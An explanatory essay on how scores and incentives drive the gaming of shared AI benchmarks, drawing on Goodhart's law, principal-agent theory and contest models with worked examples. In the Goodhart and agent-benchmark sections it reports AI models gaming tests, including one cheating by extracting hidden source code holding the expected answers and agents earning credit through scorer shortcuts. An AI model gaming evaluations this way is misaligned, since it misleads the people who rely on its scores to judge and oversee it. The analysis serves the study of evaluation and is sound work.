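# How evaluation scores and incentives shape the gaming of shared AI benchmarks

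## Benchmarks, checkpoints and the competition for a shared score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers, the organisations that build the models, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, investors and journalists treat those scores as evidence of what it can do. A high score is therefore valuable in itself. A developer can earn one by building a more capable model, but also by preparing the model for the particular test, exploiting weaknesses in how the test awards credit, or testing many versions and publishing the best result. The last three methods can raise the score without making the model more capable. *Gaming* means any action that raises a score by more than it raises the underlying capability, and *score inflation* is the part of a score that does not reflect that capability. Economists studied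 both in schools, workplaces and contests long before anyone tested language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

### Benchmarks, scorers and leaderboards

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a widely cited definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which together represent some task or ability. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of thousands of college-level multiple-choice questions, and its metric is the share a model answers correctly.

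The scorer is whatever decides if an answer earns credit. For MMLU, a short program compares the model's choice with an answer key. A coding benchmark may run the model's program against hidden tests. Essays and advice have no answer key, so a second language model or a person has to judge them.

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A model's rank on such a head-to-head board depends on its competitors' capabilities, as Raman, Fang and Chen point out in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), so a model can drop in rank without getting any worse.

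### The case for a shared test

Shared tests have twice changed the direction of AI research. In 1987, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's first speech-recognition benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the deep-learning boom. John Pavlus recounts both episodes in the introduction to his interview with computer scientist Moritz Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

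Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise researchers to keep test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and measured themselves against them repeatedly. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that the practice worked anyway and mainly produced reliable rankings. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes on which more than 15,000 papers reported results, yet its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web data that matched ImageNet only in size, and found that the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch.

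A common task also lets one group check another's claims. In *Benchmarking Culture*, an argmin summary of a conference talk, Ben Recht goes further, writing that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation and that researchers persuade one another by sharing data and code.

Hardt's evidence comes mostly from a period when rival models usually trained on the same data, so nobody could get far ahead by using more relevant training material. Language models, by contrast, train on huge collections of web text, and evaluators seldom know what a given model was trained on. "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test," Hardt writes. ImageNet's success is therefore a good argument for competition on a shared test when models have had equal preparation, but a much weaker argument for trusting a current leaderboard.

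### From training run to released model

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Developers save copies of the model at intervals, called *checkpoints*, which they can score, train further or discard. Many add *midtraining*, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data. In *post-training*, they then train the model on examples of good answers or reward it for good output. They may try several post-training recipes, each of which produces a *variant* of the model. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, Heise's article on the international report of that name, capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

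*How2Everything* (2026) scored a series of checkpoints of OLMo 2, an openly published model family, on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The version with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.06 after 20,000 training steps and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, after about 1.9 million steps. Its score rose to 6.39 after midtraining, but the final post-trained version scored slightly lower, at 5.96. Later checkpoints do not always score higher, so someone has to choose among them.

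### Three levels of competition

Competition starts inside a single project, among checkpoints and variants. Researchers choose one to train further or release, and the rest go no further. Repeated selection favours whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intends it. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes a suite of 43 tasks used for such choices, with an easy part for small experiments and a main part for decisions about the full run. Its developers held back four more benchmarks to catch overfitting, meaning improvement confined to the suite. Researchers inside a project know the training data and can repeat a test, but they cannot see how a candidate would perform on tasks outside both the suite and the held-back benchmarks. Scores also guide development, since, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes, a poor benchmark result is typically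 what prompts developers to optimise a model.

One level up, teams inside a developer compete to get their work into the released model. One team may favour a new data mixture and another a new reward method, and a manager chooses between them. The winning team can expect computing time, staff and credit. The manager sees the score each team reports, but may not know how many runs it took to get that score or how much of the team's effort went into targeting the test. Outsiders know little about this level beyond scattered remarks, such as when Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit".

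On a public leaderboard, whole developers compete, and no single party chooses between them. Users pick a product, firms sign contracts and investors place money. Branford and Kraft list what the winners gain: praise, recognition, downloads, citations and trust. Hardt adds that technology executives now cite their MMLU results to shareholders. These users, firms and investors have the least information of all, because developers usually keep secret both their training data and how many versions they tested, for example privately on Chatbot Arena, before publishing one.

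Before a developer enters a model on a leaderboard, it has already chosen that model over other internal candidates, often by their scores on similar benchmarks. This selection can inflate the model's scores before anyone outside the company sees them.

### What a score is made of

A simple sum helps to keep the sources of a score apart:

**score = underlying capability + benchmark-specific preparation + credit obtained by exploiting the scorer + luck**

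Underlying capability is the average score the model would get on new tasks of the same kind if it had no special preparation and nobody could fool the scorer.

Preparation is anything that helps a model on one benchmark but not on other tasks of the same kind. It can be familiarity with the question format, practice on near-copies of the questions, or memory of the questions themselves. Practice that teaches a general skill counts as capability instead. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) describes how released models differ in their preparation for any given test, and how benchmarks for similar skills produce contradictory rankings of the same models.

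A model exploits the scorer when its answers satisfy the scoring rule without using the skill the benchmark is meant to test. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the credit gained this way as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They audited records from 15 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Where they could compare the two scores, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 is full credit. These figures cover only cases with a working shortcut, so they are not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

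Luck in which questions a benchmark contains and randomness in a model's answers can have a large effect on the score. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the hours a human would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few tasks left that could establish an upper limit.

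*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar sum with three terms, *s = q + ξ + ε/B*. Here *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* a systematic bias, *ε* noise, and *B* the validity of the benchmark, so the noise term grows as validity falls. The bias term combines preparation and exploitation. Separating them is useful because they need different remedies. An evaluator can give every model the same preparation, but has to repair the scorer to prevent exploitation.

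Two invented models show how a ranking can go wrong.

| | Capability | Preparation | Exploited credit | Luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 64 |
| Model B | 55 | 9 | 4 | +2 | 70 |

Suppose model B outscores model A by six points on a benchmark, although A is the stronger model by seven. Repeating the test on many fresh samples of questions averages out luck and narrows B's lead to 68 to 65. Repairing the scorer as well puts A ahead, 65 to 64. The full seven-point gap appears only when both models also receive the same preparation. Inflation that raised every model's score equally would not have changed the order, which is why rankings can stay accurate even when the scores are not.

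In practice an evaluator sees only the last column, so the terms are hard to separate. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) attempts to separate them for a Claude Sonnet model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's reported accuracy was 0.840, while its genuine competence was estimated at about 0.55. Most of the gap came from counting only the questions on which the model reached an answer. With the unfinished ones included, accuracy fell to 0.626. The remaining 7.9 points may reflect earlier exposure to the questions, but this is less certain because it rests on a comparison with a different question set in the same subjects, and those questions may be harder.

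The boundaries between the parts that add up to a score are not always clear. If a model solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another, an evaluator can call that bad luck or a limit of the capability. *Position* (2025), which calls for an explicit theory of capability behind every evaluation, asks evaluators to state which they mean. Scoring errors can also lower a score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that scorers had marked as failures and found that a material share of those verdicts were wrong.

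### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They call what people want the goal and what they measure the proxy. For a benchmark, the goal is capability and the proxy is the score.

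Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If the score *M* equals capability *G* plus random error, choosing the highest *M* partly selects for lucky errors. Suppose that capability and error are normally distributed, with variances *v* and *w*, and that the errors average zero. A candidate that scores *d* points above average then has an expected capability *d × v/(v + w)* points above average. If the variances are equal, a checkpoint that scores ten points above average is, on average, five points better in capability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

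In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. This happens to benchmarks when scores approach the top of the scale. Esposito and Zhang give an item's power to tell models apart as *φ(θ − c)(1 − z)*, where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* the capability of the leading models and *z* the degree to which the item has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function *φ* peaks where difficulty matches capability, so easy items stop separating models as *c* rises. The remaining items may be hard, or they may be faulty. *The Automated Understudy*, by Notes from the Circus, quotes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, which found material faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Once models solve the sound problems, they can gain further points only by guessing, or already knowing, what a faulty test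 requires.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a judge may come to favour length. A developer who trains a model to write longer answers then gains leaderboard votes without improving the answers.

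In the *adversarial* form, a second party with its own aims manipulates the proxy because someone else relies on it. That party can be a developer that wants sales or, in effect, the model under test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this form aside because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated by, among other things, extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR dropped the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, as Notes from the Circus reports.

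The harm from optimising a score depends on how far the score can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal, so the dangerous errors are rare but enormous ones. A scorer makes such an error when it occasionally gives full marks to a worthless answer.

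### Gaming without cheating

Only some of this is misconduct. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring checkpoint in good faith and a team that drills its model on exam-style questions both raise the expected score more than the expected capability. This is gaming under the definition above, but it doesn't require breaking a rule. Shao and colleagues make the same point about agents, which can follow their instructions fully and still invalidate the measurement through ordinary web search, caching or file access.

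In one of their cases, an agent had to build a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The task description mentioned a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published design and received full credit, though the record of its run contained no independent search. The answer was correct, but the score was very weak evidence that the agent can discover sorting networks.

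## How rewarding a score redirects effort

A rewarded benchmark gives a developer a reason to move its limited computing time and researchers towards whatever raises the score. Economists worked out the basic theory for employees, with schoolteachers as the leading example. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a controversy of the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to drill the basic skills on standardised exams. Some teachers cheated, including a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating.

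In this theory, a *principal* sets a reward and an *agent* decides how to spend its effort. For a benchmark, the agent is a developer and the principal is the designer who decides what earns points, or more loosely the buyers and investors who reward a high score. A fixed reward per point is enough to distort a developer's effort, even without competitors.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent chooses an effort for each of several tasks, *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), at a personal cost *C(t)*. The efforts are worth *B(t)* to the principal, who cannot see them and has to rely on noisy signals such as test scores. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate *α* for each signal. Because the agent dislikes risk, pay that depends partly on luck is worth less to it than the same average pay without luck. The loss is ½*r*αᵀΣα, where *r* is the strength of the agent's dislike of risk and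 Σ describes the noise in the signals. The best rates maximise

**B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα**

given that the agent will choose whatever efforts suit it best. The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other.

If tasks don't interact, the principal can set each rate separately, and it should be lower when the signal is noisier. Interaction changes this. Suppose teachers divide their effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The best rate for basic skills is then

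**α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and σ₁² is the noise in the test. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ show how quickly each kind of teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ shows how much extra work on one makes the other harder. When the two compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the numerator subtracts the value of the thinking skills that go untaught. If that loss is larger than *B*₁, the best rate is negative, even if the test is exact and basic skills are worth having. When work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the principal should reward the test more strongly. So a good score on a coding benchmark should earn a large reward if preparing for it also makes a model better at unfamiliar programming work.

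Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward for a measurable task can be zero. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind dividing them however the owner wants. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends all the time on speed and the job loses its value. A fixed fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

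This result assumes that the builder can switch effort freely between tasks and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. These are strong assumptions, and neither holds exactly for AI development. No one can put developers on a fixed fee either, because the rewards for a high score come from many buyers and investors. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a second option that is closer to what a benchmark designer can do. A principal can encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it, and they expect such restrictions to be common where performance is hard to measure. A rule against training on a benchmark's own questions is one such restriction.

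In a model he published in 1992, the economist George Baker showed that the problem does not depend on risk. Baker's agent knows more than the principal about the situation it is working in, and the performance measure is a better guide to value in some situations than in others. The agent works hardest where effort raises the measure most, which may not be where effort is most valuable. The principal's best response is to weaken the incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who discussed the model before Baker published it, point out that choosing an effort level for each situation is mathematically the same as choosing one for each task, so their model covers his case.

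Adding more questions of the same kind to a benchmark reduces noise but does not change the distortion.

### A worked example

A small example without noise or risk isolates the distortion. A developer can put in genuine effort *a*, which makes its model more capable, and test-specific effort *g*, which only raises the score. These efforts cost the developer *a*²/2 and *g*²/2, so each further unit of either costs more than the last. The score is *a + kg*, where *k* is the number of points each unit of *g* earns. The developer receives a reward *b* for each point, but users benefit only from *a*.

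The developer maximises *b(a + kg) − ½a² − ½g²*. It adds genuine effort until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which gives *a = b*. The same reasoning for test-specific effort gives *g = kb*. The value created, after subtracting the cost of both efforts, is

**a − ½a² − ½g² = b − ½(1 + k²)b²**

which is largest when *b = 1/(1 + k²)*.

| *k* | Best reward *b* | Genuine effort *a* | Test-specific effort *g* | Score | Net value | Net value if *b* = 1 |
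|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

When test-specific effort earns nothing (*k* = 0), the designer should pay the full value of each point (*b* = 1). At *k* = 2, the best reward is only a fifth as large, and any reward above 0.4 is worse than none. If the designer keeps paying *b* = 1 anyway, the developer produces one unit of capability with efforts that cost 2.5 units, a net loss of 1.5 units of value. The developer still comes out 2.5 ahead because it collects 5 for its score, so the loss falls on whoever pays for the points. This case produces the highest score in the example and the worst outcome.

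A weaker reward limits the waste but doesn't make the score more accurate. In all three rows, the best reward produces a score of exactly 1, while capability falls from 1 to 0.2. At *k* = 2, four-fifths of the points come from test-specific effort at any reward. Making the benchmark harder to game helps more. Lowering *k* from 2 to 1 raises the best achievable value from 0.10 to 0.25, which no change in the reward alone could do.

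In this example, genuine effort always equals *b*, so gaming wastes resources without displacing real work. That changes if both kinds of work need the same researchers and computers, because more of one then makes the other more expensive. Adding a term ½*ag* to the cost represents this. With *k* = 2, the developer's best choice is then *a* = 0 and *g* = 2*b*, so it does no genuine work at any reward, and a higher reward only increases test preparation.

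### How much each question should count

Benchmark designers seldom decide how much a point is rewarded, but they decide how many points each question is worth. Most give every question the same weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multitask model to find better weights.

The developer divides its effort among activities such as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The list *a* gives the effort spent on each activity, and the results on the benchmark's items are *y = Aa + ε*. The matrix *A* gives how much a unit of effort on each activity improves the result on each item, and *ε* is noise with covariance Σ. The cost of effort is ½*a*ᵀ*Ca*. The designer publishes a score *v*ᵀ*y*, where *v* lists the items' weights. Another list, *w*, gives the value to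 society of improvement on each item.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. The developer maximises its expected score minus its costs and a penalty for risk, *v*ᵀ*Aa* − ½*a*ᵀ*Ca* − ½*rv*ᵀΣ*v*. Its best effort is *a** = *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*.
2. With *M* = *AC*⁻¹*A*ᵀ, this effort produces expected results of *Mv* at a cost of ½*v*ᵀ*Mv*. Haupt and colleagues call *M* improvability. An entry linking two items is large when some activity improves both cheaply.
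3. The designer maximises social value minus the developer's costs and risk, *w*ᵀ*Mv* − ½*v*ᵀ*Mv* − ½*rv*ᵀΣ*v*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *Mw* = (*M* + *r*Σ)*v*, and therefore

**v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw**

With a single item of improvability *x* and noise *s*, the formula becomes *v* = *xw*/(*x* + *rs*). If *w* = 1 and *rs* = 1, an item with *x* = 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with *x* = 9 gets 0.9. An item that is noisy and hard to improve gets little weight because rewarding it exposes the developer to risk without producing much progress. With no noise, the weight equals the item's social value, *w*. Haupt and colleagues also show that the rule holds for more general costs and production functions, although *M* then depends on the weights, so the formula no longer gives them directly.

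The formula can give too much weight to items that developers can game, because society's value *w* attaches to performance on the item, and points from test preparation count as much as points from capability. In the worked example, the improvability of the single item is 1 + *k*², so a benchmark that is easier to game counts as more improvable. With *w* = 1 and *rs* = 1, the formula gives a weight of 1/2 at *k* = 0 and 5/6 at *k* = 2. If only genuine effort has value, the correct weight at *k* = 2 is 1/6. A designer could get that weight by lowering *w* to the real value of an average point, here 1/5, but would need to know how much of the score comes from gaming.

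### An audit of the OLMES items

Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, improvability and noise for questions in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU. Their results show which questions look weak on each of the three measures. They did not compute the optimal weights, which would also require an estimate of how much developers dislike risk.

They measured value with a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to automate tasks in their jobs and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 matched each benchmark question to the work activities the question draws on most. Only 6% of the weight in the automation ranking fell on activities where workers favoured both automation and AI assistance, while between 27% and 29% fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. In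 a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions scored lower on both measures than at least one general-knowledge question.

To measure improvability, Haupt and colleagues used a family of four-billion-parameter models whose training varied in one respect at a time. They estimated how much an extra dollar spent on pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning raised the probability of a correct answer. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4% and pretraining on 14.3%. The median cost of raising the probability from 0 to 1, by extrapolation, was about $8,500 for questions where fine-tuning was cheapest and $250,000 where pretraining was. A developer that wants the highest average score therefore has a reason to concentrate on what fine-tuning can improve, which Haupt and colleagues regard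 as a distortion caused by weighting questions equally.

To measure noise, they compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in random starting point and data order. HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, had about three times as much unexplained variation as MMLU after adjustment for difficulty. Its wrong answers are machine-generated to look plausible to weak models, so small differences between training runs can change which answer the model chooses.

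The finding about mathematics is the easiest to read too much into. It shows how an audit could work under one stated criterion, but it is a weak basis for removing mathematics from benchmarks. It reflects what workers want AI to do and, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out consumers, firms, students, scientists and safety. It also depends on how questions are matched to work activities. When they replaced Claude with GPT-5.2 for this step, the new ranking of questions had a correlation of 0.67 with the original for automation and 0.50 for assistance. Weighting a question's five main activities equally, instead of giving more weight to the top ones, reduced the automation correlation to 0.33.

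The audit's cost estimates also can't separate preparation from capability. All of the supervised fine-tuning examples were mathematics problems, yet one of the cheapest questions to improve on through fine-tuning, at an estimated $385 for a 10% improvement, was an MMLU question about theories of communication in public relations. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model much about public relations. They may have made it better at answering exam questions in general, which would partly be preparation. The models are also far smaller than current commercial ones, and the pretraining estimates rest on only three checkpoints. Haupt and colleagues say they can't tell in which direction the difference in size would change the results.

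### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

Gaming wastes effort, but a buyer who reads a leaderboard cares more about whether a higher score still indicates a better model. That depends on how evenly developers inflate their scores. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses what happens when people differ in their ability to game.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, each person has a *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a *gaming ability*, which determines how easily they can do more than that. Observers see only the final action and have to guess how much of it comes from each. A student's natural action might be the test result she would get without special preparation, and her gaming ability might depend on whether her parents can pay for coaching. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation becomes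 easier, the final action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

Extending the worked example shows why. Suppose developer A's model has a natural capability of 10 and its *k* is 1. Developer B's model has a natural capability of 8, but B is better at preparing for tests and its *k* is 2. A reward of *b* adds *b* to the capability of both models, and their scores become 10 + 2*b* for A and 8 + 5*b* for B. B therefore scores higher once *b* passes two-thirds. At *b* = 0.2, A leads by 10.4 to 9, but at *b* = 1, B leads by 13 to 12, although A's model is still two points more capable.

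The same thing happens across a large group of developers. If natural capability has variance *V*, *k*² has variance *U*, and the two are independent, capability accounts for *V*/(*V* + *b*²*U*) of the variance in scores. When *V* = *U*, this share is 80% at *b* = 0.5, 50% at *b* = 1 and 20% at *b* = 2.

This calculation treats the reward as fixed. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the reward depends on what observers conclude from the action, and observers know that gaming happens. They can discount every score by the average amount of gaming, but they can't tell which scores deserve a larger discount, so knowing about the problem doesn't remove it.

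Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the original observers. *Muddled Information* discusses applications to credit scoring, school testing and web searching, and the same logic plausibly applies to benchmarks. Researchers may learn a good deal from a benchmark for years while little depends on the results. Once investors begin to follow the scores, developers have more reason to prepare for the test, and researchers learn less from it.

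### When win rates reward the wrong improvements

Rewarding a score can redirect effort even if every point reflects a real improvement, because developers may work on improvements that users need less. Users can choose a different model for each task, so they benefit when models have different strengths. For example, LMArena reports that a system that sends each question to a suitable model is rated higher than any individual model.

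In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) asked whether developers have an incentive to build such a varied set. Their main result is that *win rate*, the probability that a user picks a given model, can reward developers for making their models more alike, which leaves users worse off. This holds whether a developer adds a model to the market or changes an existing one, with the other models held fixed.

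In the paper's model, an AI model's answers on a task have a value *v*. Users usually prefer better answers but sometimes make mistakes, so they choose a model with probability proportional to exp(*v*/*β*), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. A small improvement in *v* raises the model's win rate *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)/*β* per unit. This gain is largest when *p* is one half, so a developer gains most from improving on tasks where its model is close to its rivals and least where it is already far ahead.

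Two invented models illustrate the consequence. Model X is strong at coding and weak at law, while model Y is better at law. With *β* = 1, a small improvement gives X the following gains per unit of value.

| Task | Value of X | Value of Y | X's win rate | Gain in win rate | Gain to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Law | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

If X's developer wants a higher win rate, it would do best to improve X at law, where Y is already better, but users would gain about fifteen times as much from an improvement in coding. Improving X at law helps users so little because most users with legal questions already choose Y, and a somewhat better X draws some of them away from the stronger model. If X were even further behind, improving it would make users worse off overall. Donahue and Raghavan show more generally that adding or improving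 a model does not always help users when they choose imperfectly.

Donahue and Raghavan propose a remedy called *weighted win rate*, which multiplies the probability that a user picks a model by the value of its answer. With this score, a small improvement in the invented example earns X's developer about 1.20 for coding and 0.47 for law, so the reward now favours coding, as users would want. They prove that the change improves developers' incentives to specialise and increases the benefit to users, and report that their theoretical results carry over to benchmark data. This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that win rates have led real developers to make their models more alike.

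Actual leaderboards also differ slightly from this model, because a board that fits one rating to all its votes does not reward exactly the average win rate across tasks. Raman and colleagues point out that when models' strengths vary by category, there may be no single rating that reproduces their win rates in every category.

To use weighted win rate, a leaderboard would need to measure how valuable each answer was. Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking users to choose the answer they prefer and rate it, for example from 1 to 10 or with stars. Developers could then aim for high ratings as well as wins. If users rate long or flattering answers higher than they deserve, weighted win rate would reward those answers too.

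## What changes when the reward depends on rank

A fixed reward per point gives a developer the same incentive whatever its rivals do. On a leaderboard, however, attention and business may go mainly to the top model, in which case an extra point matters only if it changes the order. A *rank-based reward* depends on a contestant's position relative to its rivals, and economists call a competition for such rewards a contest or a tournament.

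Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, used contests to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills have not. Lazear and Rosen treat the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone still competing for the job.

### Two contestants and a prize gap

In their basic model, two workers each choose an average output *μ* at a cost *C(μ)*, and each further unit costs more than the last. Actual output is *μ + ε*, where *ε* is luck. The worker with the higher output receives a prize *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂, regardless of the margin.

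Worker 1 wins if the difference in luck, *ε*₂ − *ε*₁, is smaller than *μ*₁ − *μ*₂. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of that difference, worker 1 wins with probability *F*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) and expects a payoff of

**W₂ + (W₁ − W₂)F(μ₁ − μ₂) − C(μ₁)**

Worker 1 raises *μ*₁ until the next unit would cost more than it adds to the expected prize, which gives *C′*(*μ*₁) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂)*f*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂), where *f* is the density of the difference in luck. Worker 2 faces the same problem, so both choose the same output and the condition becomes

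**C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) f(0)**

The marginal cost of effort equals the prize gap times *f*(0), the density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck. This density measures how likely the workers are to finish so close together that a little extra effort would change the winner. If each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, then *f*(0) = 1/(2*σ*√π), or about 0.28/*σ*.

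The right-hand side works like a reward per point. In the earlier example, a developer with a reward of *b* per point chose genuine effort *a = b* and test-specific effort *g = kb*. Two such developers competing in a contest choose the same efforts, with *b* = (*W*₁ − *W*₂)*f*(0). The table uses *k* = 2, so a unit of test-specific effort adds twice as many points as a unit of genuine effort.

| Prize gap | Noise *σ* | Reward per point *b* | Genuine effort *a* | Test-specific effort *g* | Expected score | Net value per developer |
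|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 2.82 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 2.82 | −0.23 |

Doubling the prize gap has the same effect as halving the noise. Either change doubles both genuine effort and gaming, so four-fifths of the points still come from gaming. A benchmark designer can halve the noise by quadrupling the number of independent questions. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it also makes each point more valuable to a developer that wants to come first. Only noise that affects the models differently matters here. If a batch of questions turns out to be unusually hard for both models, both lose the same number of points and their order doesn't change.

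Rewarding rank can still work as well as paying a fixed rate in principle. Lazear and Rosen prove that, for workers who don't mind risk, a firm can choose the prize gap so that a contest produces the same effort as an ideal piece rate. The gap has to be larger when the measure is noisier. They also point out that it may be cheaper for a firm to observe who did better than to measure how much each person produced. But the firm in their model chooses both prizes. On an AI leaderboard, customers and investors determine the gap between first and second place, and nobody adjusts it when developers find a new way to prepare for the test.

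A contest can also have too little noise. Lazear and Rosen write that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." Suppose *σ* falls to 0.5 in the example while the gap stays at 2. Under the formula, each developer would spend 3.18 on effort, but an even chance of winning is worth only 1 more than the loser's prize, so each would rather not compete. If one gives up, though, the other can win with much less effort, which gives the first a reason to come back. No pair of definite choices is stable, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

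Incentives also depend on how close the rivals are. With *σ* = 1, an expected lead of two points cuts the reward for another point to 37% of its value in an even contest, and a lead of four points cuts it to 2%. The reduction is the same for the leader and the follower, so the pressure is greatest between near-equals. Lazear and Rosen show that handicaps can restore efficient competition between unequal workers if everyone knows their abilities in advance. Separate leaderboards for small and large models would be a rough equivalent. They would give developers of small models a reason to compete, and therefore a stronger motive to game the test.

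### How the number of contestants matters

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of contests in work on rent-seeking, where people spend resources to obtain a favour such as a government licence. Each of *n* contestants spends money to win a prize worth *V*, and each contestant's probability of winning equals their share of the total spent.

A contestant that spends *x* while the others spend *X* in total expects a profit of *Vx*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*. An extra dollar raises the expected prize by *VX*/(*x* + *X*)² dollars, so the contestant stops when this equals one. If all contestants are alike, *X* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends

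**x = V(n − 1)/n²**

Two contestants competing for a $100 million prize spend $25 million each, or $50 million together. Ten contestants spend only $9 million each, but together they spend $90 million, which is most of the prize. Each contestant's expected profit falls from $25 million to $1 million. More competition therefore reduces effort per contestant but raises total effort.

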